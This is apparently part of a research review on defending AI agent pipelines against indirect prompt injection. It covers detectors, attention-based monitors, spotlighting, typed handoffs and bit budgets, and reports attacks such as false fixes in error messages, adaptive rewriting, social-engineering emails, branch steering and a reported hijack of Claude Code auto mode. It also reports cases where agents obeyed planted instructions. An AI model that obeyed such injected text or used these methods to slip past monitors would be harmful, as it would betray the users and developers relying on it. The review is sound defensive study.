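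Reproducing the fault does not help when the failure is real and only the remedy is false, as in Malla and Siby's checkout scenario. To avoid the false remedy, the agent would have to ignore the suggested fix and work out the repair from the code. That would make it worse at ordinary work, because many error messages suggest the right fix. For example, when a build fails because a package is missing, the error usually names the package, and installing it is usually the correct repair.

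## Filters and model training at the point where the page is read

A coding agent that receives a false remedy in an ordinary-looking error message has little evidence that the remedy is false, so it would be better to stop the attacker's text earlier. In the payments pipeline, a developer can first try to do this at handoff 1, before the browser agent uses the page. The developer can put a detector in front of the agent to block suspicious pages, mark the page's text as untrusted, or choose a model trained to ignore instructions in web pages. The developer can also apply these defences to the browser agent's report at handoff 2. They work fairly well on attacks that already circulate on the web, but much less well on attacks written to get past them.

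### How a detector classifies a page

A detector is a model that scores a piece of text. If the score is above a chosen threshold, ordinary software blocks the page. Detection is difficult because harmless pages are also full of instructions, such as button labels, help text and installation steps. If the poisoned training pages come from one source and the clean ones from another, the detector may only learn to tell the sources apart.

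Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, got around this by pairing every poisoned page with a clean copy. They started from about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models voted on each page, which left about 58,000 with an apparent injection. The researchers kept the injected text word for word, rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy, and made a second copy without the injection. After further checks, and with some examples added from an earlier dataset, they had 38,675 pairs.

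They used 29,500 of these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model by current standards. It gives a poisoned page *x*⁺ the score *f*(*x*⁺) and its clean twin *x*⁻ the score *f*(*x*⁻), and training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

½ [BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for classifying a page wrongly or without confidence. The last term is a penalty that shrinks as the poisoned page's score rises above its twin's. In this term, *m* sets the desired gap, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because the twins differ only in the injection, the detector can reduce this penalty only by responding to the injection.

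In use, the detector scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the whole page the highest of those scores, so one malicious passage counts as much on a long page as on a short one.

### Misses and false alarms

Browser agents can read a page as HTML (its source code), Markdown (a simplified text version), or an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers). The catch rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report for a test set in which half the pages were poisoned.

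| Detector | Format | Poisoned pages caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | HTML | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | About 80% | 4.0% |

The small detector beats much larger general models that were given only a written policy. A developer can adjust its threshold to reduce either misses or false alarms, but the other then increases. On Markdown, for example, a stricter threshold cuts false alarms from 7.4% to 0.9%, but the detector then catches only about 84% of poisoned pages.

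False alarms matter more on the real web, where far fewer than half of all pages contain an injection. If one page in 1,000 did, even the HTML version would flag about 14 clean pages for each poisoned one it caught. The browser agent would have to go without those clean pages, or someone would have to review them.

The data also favours the detector because it contains few injections of the kind that matters for the payments library. Chen and colleagues classify 96% of their injections as explicit in style and only 1% as stealthy, the category that would include an extra line in a list of installation steps. The collection method may explain part of the imbalance. A page entered the dataset only if an existing classifier or a search for telltale phrases flagged it and most of the models' votes labelled it an injection, so an injection that looked like ordinary advice would probably have been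 left out.

One finding does favour a separate detector over trusting the agent. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same poisoned pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. A model can evidently recognise an injection when asked to look for one and still follow it during another task.

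### Attackers who revise their text

The injections collected from real websites succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks when Chen and colleagues replayed them against seven agents. The researchers then simulated an attacker who could rewrite the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

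Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded much more often than attacks that had to change something in its environment, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. This is bad news for a pipeline whose browser agent can only write a report. Removing the agent's other tools protects against attacks on its environment, but an attacker only needs to distort its answer at handoff 2.

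Placing BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered this persistent attacker's success rate from 79% to 60% after eight attempts, and from 94% to 84% after 64. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%, mainly by blocking clean pages.

The simulated attacker got detailed feedback on every failure, which the author of a web page usually lacks. But many browser agents are commercial products, so an attacker can buy one and test attacks on it beforehand. The eight-attempt figure may be closer to what a casual attacker would manage, and the 64-attempt figure to what someone seeking access to a shop's payment code would manage.

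### Checking the text behind an action

A page detector has to classify text without information about what the agent will do with it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) runs when the agent is about to act and looks for the text that led to the action.

When a language model produces a token, it gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. These attention weights are a rough guide to which passages influenced the result. AgentWatcher averages them over windows of ten tokens, picks the three windows with the highest averages and keeps some of the text around each, roughly 600 tokens in all. A second model, the monitor, compares those passages with the user's task, the proposed action and a written list of rules. It gives a short explanation and quotes any injection it finds, so a person can see why it flagged an injection, which a bare score would not show.

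On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents with tools, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. On a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48% of its ordinary tasks. One false alarm involved an email that might have made a cautious person hesitate too. The user wanted a pencil set, and the monitor flagged a genuine email in which a friend asked the user to buy a light bulb and supplied login details to pay for it.

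The success rate stayed between 3% and 9% against six attacks aimed at the monitor as well as the agent. Wang and colleagues ran those tests on one set of code-completion tasks, and they describe strong adaptive attacks as an unsolved problem. Their search methods and tasks differed from those in *BrowseSafe++*, so the two sets of results don't show which defence is stronger.

Each check takes about eight seconds on a high-end chip, which is too slow to run at every step. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running commands or reading credentials. In the payments pipeline, the install command would be one of these actions.

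However, two of the monitor's rules might let the extra package through. One treats instructions as harmless if the task requires them. The other treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, so a monitor may accept a cinema website's directions for buying a ticket when the user asked for that site. The shop's developer named the payments library's documentation, which contains the attacker's line. But without these rules, the monitor could flag every installation guide on the web.

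### Training a model to rank its sources

Model makers also try to make the agent itself resistant to injection by training it to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, which is the order role tags are meant to convey. A trainer can take an ordinary task, plant a conflicting instruction in the retrieved material, and reward the model for answering as if the instruction weren't there.

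Meta-SecAlign is a modified version of Meta's Llama models. Its trainers supplied pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, one that did the user's task and one that obeyed the planted text, and adjusted the model to prefer the first. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of training adds no delay when the model runs. However, the maker has to repeat it for each new model.

Marking untrusted text is an easier way to separate it from instructions. Software can put labels before and after a web page, or it can alter the text throughout, for instance by putting an unusual character between words, which is called spotlighting. The prompt includes an instruction to treat marked text as information and never as a command. The model still has to follow that instruction, and Ye and colleagues' measurements of role confusion suggest that a passage's style can affect how the model treats it more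 than its label does.

### Two independent tests

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit that turns existing tests of agents' abilities into injection tests. The toolkit finds places where outside text enters a task, chooses a goal for the attacker, and rewrites the planted text for up to 12 rounds. The table gives results for DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash on Terminal-Bench, where agents do command-line work similar to a coding agent's.

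| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 82% |
| Spotlighting | 38% | 78% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 22% | 69% |
| DataSentinel, a trained detector | 29% | 73% |

This part of the test had only 45 attacks, so spotlighting's improvement amounts to three fewer successful attacks and could easily be chance. Spotlighting did better in a simulated set of consumer apps, where it cut the attack success rate from 50% to 25% with very little loss in the agent's performance. In those apps, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 than against DeepSeek's model, but still more than 20% of the time.

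With Meta-SecAlign, attacks succeeded only 2% of the time in the consumer apps, but the agent also completed only 23% of the ordinary tasks. It runs on a different and apparently much weaker base model, so the attack success rate may be low partly because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. The result is little evidence of whether the training would protect a capable model.

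*METAPI* also found that attackers did better when they altered an action the agent was already going to take than when they tried to add a new one. Adding one package to an install command the agent must run anyway is an alteration of this kind.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 kinds of attack. With no defence, 20% of attacks succeeded on average. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5 and 8% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, apparently because GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate prerequisites for the user's task. It then carried them out along with that task, which it completed in 94% of attacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as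 evidence that the model resists attacks.

On a harder subset of attacks, 58% succeeded without defences. Explicit instructions not to obey embedded commands reduced this to 14%, and labels around each piece of outside text reduced it to about 26%. Two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, left it at 44%. They are designed to catch harmful conversations, and a request to change a configuration file is not harmful in that sense.

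The good result for plain instructions is hard to reconcile with *CARI*, where a general warning gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost no protection. The models and attacks were different, and the effect of an instruction seems to vary widely between models. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same planted text against every defence, while *METAPI* kept rewriting its planted text. This difference probably explains some of the gap between their result for labels and *METAPI*'s disappointing result for spotlighting on the command line.

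Nguyen and colleagues then took attacks that had worked in their simple research program and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 22% still worked. The commercial tools seem to provide some protection, although attacks tuned to one program would be expected to do worse in another.

### Checking the report as well as the page

A developer could run the same detector again on the browser agent's report. The report is short, so the check takes little compute, and it could catch text that the detector missed on the page. It would also catch a report in which a hijacked browser agent openly passes on the attacker's orders.

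It would do less about an instruction that the browser agent has paraphrased, since the telltale wording may be gone. *INFUSE* tested a defence that rewrites outside text before the agent reads it, in the hope that this would break any injection. The attack success rate fell by only 16 points on average and rose for two of the five models, so rewording does not reliably stop an injected instruction. A detector trained on web pages, such as BrowseSafe-Guard, was also not trained on browser agents' reports and may need retraining on good and poisoned examples of them.

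AgentWatcher's approach suits handoff 2 somewhat better because the monitor has access to the coding agent's task and the action it is about to take. But the monitor could trace the extra package only as far as a sentence in the report, and could not determine whether that sentence originated with a maintainer or a stranger.

### Attacks that resemble social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argued that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. Early injections were direct orders to the model. As models learned to ignore those, attackers began inventing believable situations. OpenAI's example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, is an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. The email claims that the assistant already has permission to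 look up and submit an employee's details, and it worked in half of the tests.

OpenAI says that filters placed between the agent and the outside world usually miss attacks this well developed. To catch them, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the information needed to check it. The claim that the payments library needs a second package is one such lie.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot fraud but expects some fraud to succeed anyway, so its software caps the refunds. For ChatGPT, OpenAI likewise looks for combinations of a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user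 the information and asks for confirmation.

This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it gives little reason to leave them out. OpenAI is describing the most effective attacks, while *BrowseSafe++* suggests that most of the injections already on the web are blunt. Removing the blunt ones is cheap, since BrowseSafe-Guard costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, against $19 or more for the frontier models in the comparison. A filter also leaves a record of what it blocked, from which a developer may learn that somebody has tampered with a page. OpenAI itself credits training with defeating most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT, before its other check comes into play.

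### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and over time they stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each tool call instead. Anthropic announced in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that auto mode was the default for most individual and team plans.

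Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the arrangement. The firm ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Boris Cherny of Anthropic attributed the result to layers of defence: the model's training, probes that check what it reads and a classifier that checks its intentions. Willison wrote that Anthropic was "making big claims" and that he would love to believe them.

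On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that asking Claude Code to summarise a website could lead it to run an attacker's code. This happened in 60% to 80% of attempts in a small sample. The model was Opus 5, then about a month old (its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 24 July). *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. That answer does not dispute the finding, and it is odd from a company whose evaluation had just put the attack success rate at 0.00%.

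The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If all 720 attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. The test would therefore give an upper bound on *p* of roughly 0.4% at 95% confidence.

But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. If the outcome rarely changes between runs, the test provides little more information than 72 independent attempts. Solving (1 − *p*)⁷² = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 4%, ten times the previous bound. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how much the outcome varies from run to run.

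Even the 4% bound applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Rehberger instead developed an attack for this product, and kept working until he had one that succeeded, as a serious attacker would. His percentage is imprecise (eight successes in ten attempts, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%), but a single attack that works most of the time is enough to show that the risk from a determined attacker is far from zero.

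The Trajectory Labs result is still useful because it suggests that an attacker who reuses a familiar kind of injection against Claude Code will probably fail, which could not be said of most of the agents in the earlier sections. Rehberger says auto mode cannot replace running the agent in an isolated environment and watching what it does, and his result supports that.

### One missed page in a hundred

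A low miss rate also protects less than it seems to when an attacker can try many times. If a filter misses 1% of poisoned pages and the browser agent reads 100 pages, each with a different injection, the filter has about a 63% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 2% miss rate that BrowseSafe-Guard achieved on HTML, that chance is about 87%.

This assumes the misses are independent. If an attacker copied one injection onto 100 pages, the filter would be more likely to catch all of them or none. A missed injection also has to influence the browser agent, and the browser agent's report then has to influence the coding agent, so a successful attack is less likely than a miss.

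Multiplying the failure rates of different layers gives their combined failure rate only if their failures are unrelated. In Chen and colleagues' test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the original injections succeeded on 41 tasks without a filter. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original poisoned pages, so if its misses had been unrelated to the model's weaknesses, about two injections should still have succeeded, but 14 did. The text that got past the filter may also have been unusually effective against the model.

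Some of the 14 may have another explanation. Many injections aim only to disrupt the user's task, and a filter that removes the page can do this for the attacker. Anyone allowed to comment on the payments library's documentation could post something blatantly suspicious, and the browser agent might then lose access to the installation notes.

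## Replacing the browser agent's free text with fixed fields

A filter has to detect malicious reports from the browser agent, but a report that lists one unneeded package looks much like a legitimate one. A designer can instead restrict the report to a version number and a few answers chosen from preset lists. Even an attacker who completely controls the browser agent then cannot send the coding agent a sentence.

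In free-form text, an attacker can include a package name, a false error and a made-up reason for an odd step, and the coding agent processes it all with the same model that follows the developer's instructions. A typed handoff accepts only fixed fields, such as numbers, yes/no values and choices from a preset list. Ordinary software can check each field before passing it on, without judging anyone's intentions. But the coding agent also loses the explanations and examples from legitimate pages.

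### The dual-model pattern

Willison proposed an early version of this separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model can use powerful tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools that can do harm, and the designer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

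Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a variable name, then requests a summary of that variable. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary under a second name. The privileged model, which never reads the email, writes a reply containing the second name, and the controller replaces that name with the summary before showing the reply to the user.

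This works when the assistant only has to move text around, but not when its next step depends on the text's content. In the payments pipeline, a privileged coding agent could have the installation notes summarized and shown to the developer. It could not write code from them, because it would receive only a variable name in place of the notes.

Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Software can confirm that the model's answer is one of those categories and safely pass it on. He warned against feeding less restricted output from one model into another, because injected text can make the first model repeat it, perhaps in a modified form. A browser agent that sends an ordinary free-text report to a coding agent creates this kind of chain.

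Willison called the pattern "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would make the extra work useless. He later welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that addresses a flaw in the pattern by checking where the data in each step is allowed to go.

### JSON that still contains prose

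OpenAI advises developers to replace freely generated text between steps with structured outputs, which follow a format the developer sets. Its examples are preset choices, fixed schemas and required field names. OpenAI warns that some risk remains even when developers also isolate the agents.

A preset list of values gives more protection than a required field name, because it restricts what the browser agent can say and not just where it says it. A field in JSON, a common format for named fields, can still hold a whole paragraph of free text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a message format of this kind. Each message has a sender, a recipient and one of eight types, such as "inform" or "request", followed by natural-language content of any length. Software inserts that content into the receiving agent's prompt, so the format helps with routing messages but does not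 stop an injected instruction from reaching the agent.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested JSON and agent separation independently. They started with 22,899 injected emails from a public contest and kept the 649 that made a single GPT-5-mini agent send an unauthorized message. They then split the work between a reader with no email tool and an actor that saw only the reader's summary. In the JSON version, the summary had fields for the sender, subject, body and any action items.

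| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent, JSON summary | 92 (14.2%) |
| Two agents, ordinary text | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 |

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from separating the agents. The drop from two successes to none is too small to show that JSON added anything, and 63.7% of the summaries in that last setup still contained injected content. The actor did not act on it, but contestants had written these emails to persuade a single assistant, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive a summary. The figures also somewhat overstate the effect of every defence, because models do not behave identically each time and some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

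An "action items" field would be especially risky in the payments pipeline. The coding agent's job is to carry out the installation steps it receives, so an extra step in that field would look like part of the assignment.

Fixed fields also make missing information easy to spot, which is useful even when there is no attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends them wherever two agents communicate and gives the example of a travel booking. A chatbot that passes on a plain-text request may omit details the booking agent needs, while a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class shows which details are missing.

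### Type-directed privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns Willison's exception into a general method. The quarantined agent can send the privileged agent only integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values, and choices from a finite list that the developer has checked in advance. It can combine several of these values in one report. It can also store free-form text under a variable name, as in Willison's pattern, provided that the privileged agent never reads the text.

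None of the four types can express an instruction in words. However, each integer in a long list could stand for a letter, and a model might decode the message, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. A single integer needs a limit too, since a 100-digit number can carry about as much information as 55 characters drawn from letters, digits and underscores. A preset list is only as safe as the source of its options. If the browser agent could add an option it found on the page, the attacker could write text again.

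Many model providers can force a model's output to fit a schema. As a fallback, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention checking the format afterwards and asking the model to try again if the check fails. With either method, error messages sent to the coding agent should not quote the rejected output, because any attacker's text in it would then reach the coding agent.

The browser agent needs a separate field for reporting genuine failures. In the Cornell Tech experiments, it passed on a false error together with the attacker's supposed fix. If the field accepted only preset failure codes, the agent could still wrongly report that a page required a login, but it could not include the fix.

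The designer also has to limit what the coding agent sends back to the browser agent, because an agent that can open a web address can put a secret in that address, as the Antigravity demonstration showed. Jacob and colleagues place no restrictions on what the privileged agent tells the quarantined one, reasoning that the quarantined agent has no control over which actions are taken, but this is not safe when the quarantined agent is a browser agent.

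### A bug-fixing agent that never reads the bug report

The hardest of Jacob and colleagues' three tests was fixing bugs in real software projects. A quarantined agent reads a bug report, which a stranger may have written, and investigates a copy of the repository. It then fills in the fields below, repeating the last three for each region of code that seems relevant.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
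| Kind of bug | One of 52 categories, such as a race condition |
| Size of the fix | Small, spread over several places, or complex |
| File | A number from a list of the repository's files |
| Role of the region | One of eight, such as the likely location of the bug |
| First and last line | Two integers |

Software numbers the files before the job starts. The quarantined agent identifies a file only by its number, which the software converts back into a name afterwards, so an attacker can at most select a file that already exists.

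A planning agent that has not seen the bug report uses these fields and a clean copy of the repository to write three plans in ordinary prose. A judge that has seen the bug report compares the plans but returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then edits another clean copy, using the fields and the chosen plan. The plan gives the privileged agent a written explanation from a model that has read only the fields and the project's own code.

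Jacob and colleagues compared this design with an undefended agent on 180 bugs, after adding an instruction to create an unrelated file to each bug report. The other two tests used a shopping agent, which received scores from 0 to 10 instead of the text of product reviews, and a calendar agent, which received time slots instead of emails.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed |
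|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The undefended bug-fixing agent created the attacker's file in 178 of 180 runs, and the typed version never did. Although the researchers tried only one wording, this result is more meaningful than a zero from a filter because the injected text never reached the agent with write access. A more persuasive wording would not have reached it either.

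The typed agent fixed about a third fewer bugs, 81 instead of 123. The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, presumably because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything they need from a review or an email. A bug report often explains what the software should have done, which is much harder to express in preset categories.

### An API description for the coding agent

The documentation-reading assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine is closer to the payments library. In the safest design they could suggest, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal API description, which lists the functions a program can call and the inputs each one takes. The coding agent sees only this description, which must follow strict formatting rules, such as a 30-character limit on function names.

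They say an injection is unlikely to survive if the rules are strict enough. This is rightly a weaker claim than Jacob and colleagues make, because a function's name is still text that an attacker may be able to choose.

### Fourteen bits and 179 bits

When the browser agent reports only through fixed fields, we can calculate how much information it can pass to the coding agent. A field with *n* possible values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, and the limits for separate fields add up. If the report on the payments library has only three fields, for example, its limit is the sum of those three.

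| Field | Allowed values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Installation method | One of eight | 3 |
| Supports the new card | Yes or no | 1 |
| Recommended release, by its place in a list of releases | An integer from 0 to 1023 | 10 |

The report carries 14 bits, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible messages. Software could check all of them for dangerous combinations before the system is used. None of them can include the attacker's extra package, because no field can hold a package name. If the library needs a second package, its maintainers can declare it as a dependency, and the package manager will install it without the browser agent.

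A function name can use 63 symbols, made up of 26 lower-case letters, 26 capitals, ten digits and the underscore. A 30-character name can therefore carry 30 × log₂ 63, or about 179 bits, which is enough for a short command of four or five short words joined by underscores. A description with 20 such names can carry nearly 3,600 bits. A designer could reduce this further by checking the names against the library's published code and discarding any that do not appear there. Someone who can edit only the documentation would then be unable to invent a name.

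The kind of content a field can hold matters as well as its capacity. In a repository of 1,024 files with 1,024 lines each, a region in Jacob and colleagues' bug report takes about 32 bits: ten for the file, three for its role and 19 for the two line numbers. With five regions, the whole report carries about 167 bits, nearly as much as the 30-character name. But the name can consist of the attacker's words, which a model is much more likely to mistake for an order than a list of positions in the developer's own files.

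Sending more reports also lets more information through. Thirteen of the three-field reports carry 182 bits, slightly more than the name. The agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) can ask an isolated model as many questions as it needs about hidden parts of a page, and it receives each answer as a number, a date, a yes/no value or a preset choice. No single answer can tell the agent to visit another site, but a long series of answers gives an attacker more chances to steer it.

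### A budget for outside influence

*Trident* (2026) limits the total information that untrusted text can pass to its planning model. That model never reads the text itself, but sends questions with specified answer types to a second model that does. For each question, ordinary software subtracts log₂ of the number of permitted answers from a budget, whatever the answer is. It keeps a separate budget for signals that a request succeeded or failed, because an attacker can sometimes cause a failure and so use the signal to send a bit. Longer answers stay in named variables that the planning model cannot read.

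If the answer budget is β bits and the signal budget is σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action for the planner, given the same trusted inputs and random choices. The paper gives a computer-checked proof of this limit, and the proof does not depend on any model behaving well.

On a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which let outside content determine part of the plan, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even the lower figures allow 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, courses of action. *Trident* set the bit budgets high enough that they never ran out, so its low attack success rates came from sealing the text, rules about permitted actions and human review.

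It also tested typed messages between agents. A coordinator gave work to specialist agents, which could read outside material and act within their own areas, such as email or the calendar. The specialists' reports carried recognizable pieces of the injected text to the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs without the defence and in one of 90 with it. That one match was a set of booking dates the user had supplied, so it was probably a false alarm. The attack success rate fell from 37% to 1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 69% to 62%. The test was run only once, with GPT-4.1 and one style of injection.

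*PerMIT* (2026) applies a similar restriction to agents' stored memories. Its privileged model can receive only replies from a fixed set, such as an acknowledgement or a failure, and can read only text copied word for word from trusted parts of the memory.

### False values that fit the field

A typed handoff blocks the attacker's text, but it doesn't verify that the values are true. In the three-field payments report, a hijacked browser agent could recommend an old release with a known security flaw. The version number would be in the permitted range, so the coding agent would have no reason to reject it.

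Format checks have the same limit. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes passing on only the fields an agent needs and checking that their values make sense, for example that an age is between 0 and 120 and that a city exists. These checks would reject an injected sentence but would still accept a plausible false value, such as an age of 40.

A preset list can also include unsafe options. Choosing from a registry of a million packages takes only 20 bits, but if anyone can publish there, the options include whatever the attacker has published. Even a one-bit field can do harm if one of its two values leads to a dangerous action.

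Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the privileged agent with false information, but they exclude such attacks from their threat model, calling them "arguably distinct from prompt injection". That is a reasonable use of the term, but their claim that the bug-fixing agent's changes are guaranteed to be safe goes too far. A hijacked quarantined agent could report a working login check as the location of a logic error. It might also persuade the judge, which has read the same bug report, to choose the worst of the three plans. The privileged agent might notice that the login check works, but if it didn't, the typed fields would not prevent the damage.

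Researchers have measured a related attack on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Before they read anything untrusted, these agents write a plan with branches for what they may find on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) coined the term "branch steering" for using false information to send such an agent down a harmful branch of its plan. The attacker adds no instructions, because the plan already contains the harmful branch.

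Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tried 74 branch steering attacks on an agent that keeps its planning model away from untrusted content, and 65 succeeded. Against an ordinary agent without this separation, 67 succeeded. The separation evidently gave almost no protection against false observations. The attacks were designed to exploit this weakness, so the figures are weak evidence about injections in general.

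Before the agent reads anything, the researchers' own system, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact and, where it has a description of the site, which values the branch may send. If only the untrusted page can supply a value that matters for security, COBRA asks the user. None of the attacks in Zingrillo and colleagues' benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. COBRA does not check whether an observation is true, so an attacker can still choose the branch, but the branch can only do what its limits allow.

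In the payments pipeline, the library's name should therefore come from the developer's request, and the report should supply only details that the developer is willing to let a stranger choose. Provenance labels, which record where each value came from, can help software enforce this.

Comparing several sources can also expose a false value. The shopping agent used the median of the review scores, which a single dishonest review can hardly change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a separate quarantined model reads each document, so a poisoned document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. For the payments library, one model could take the recommended release from the documentation and another from the maintainers' repository. If an attacker had changed only the documentation, the two answers would differ, and software could refer the disagreement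 to the developer. This would not help if the attacker controlled both sources.

### What the coding agent loses

An API description might list the payments library's function for charging a card and its amount parameter, but leave out whether the amount is in euros or cents, or whether the shop can safely retry after a timeout. Programmers often learn such details from a worked example or a sentence of explanation, and a wrong guess about retrying could lead the shop to charge a customer twice.

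A designer can add fields for some of these points, such as a preset choice of currency units, but has to anticipate each question. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs before they settled on the fields for their bug-fixing agent.

The loss could be greater for the payments library than for those bugs. With the bugs, the planning agent could recover some of the missing explanation from the repository, which the design treats as trusted. A new library is explained mostly on its own pages, which the coding agent is not supposed to read. A well-known library would be easier, because the coding agent's model may have learned to use it in training and need only the current version number.

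Withholding text does not always matter much. *Trident* examines the records of 48 failed runs and reports that only one failed because it needed text the system kept sealed. In most of the others, a model chose the wrong record, value or tool, answered a question incorrectly, or stopped too early. But those tasks involved banking, email, office messages and travel, where an agent often needs only an amount, a date or a name.

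The developer can also read the sealed explanation and write an instruction for the coding agent. This restores the missing detail and puts a person between the page and the code, but the developer has to do some of the work that the pipeline was meant to save. This safeguard depends on the developer not copying a passage from the page. Willison warned in 2023 that users who paste in untrusted text defeat the dual-model pattern.

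### Short hints instead of fixed types

Some of the researchers behind the typed bug-fixing agent later worked on *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which argues that rigid types often make agents much less useful and force developers to design a new set of fields for each kind of task. *Twin Agent* instead allows free-form text across the handoff but keeps it very short.

The Explore Agent reads the untrusted bug report, and the Safe Agent edits the code without seeing the report. The Explore Agent can also see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so at each step it can send a brief hint about what to do next instead of summarizing the whole report. Software cuts off or blocks hints that exceed a length limit, and an injection detector checks the rest.

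Hu and colleagues tested this on software bugs and on two benchmarks of agents with other tools. They report that it prevented the injection attacks they tried while keeping the agents useful. Developers can also trade safety against usefulness by changing a single setting, the limit on the length of hints.

The design relies on the assumption that current frontier models are hard to hijack with a short message. Hu and colleagues base this on their observation that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to be long, because the attacker has to talk the model out of its task. Unlike a typed field, a short hint gives no guarantee, and an agent that receives many hints may receive a fairly long message in pieces.

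The assumption is also weakest for the attack on the payments library, which does not require the coding agent to abandon its task. The attacker only needs the agent to treat one more package as a requirement of the library. A hint to that effect could fit in a few words and would look like the kind of help the Explore Agent is meant to give.

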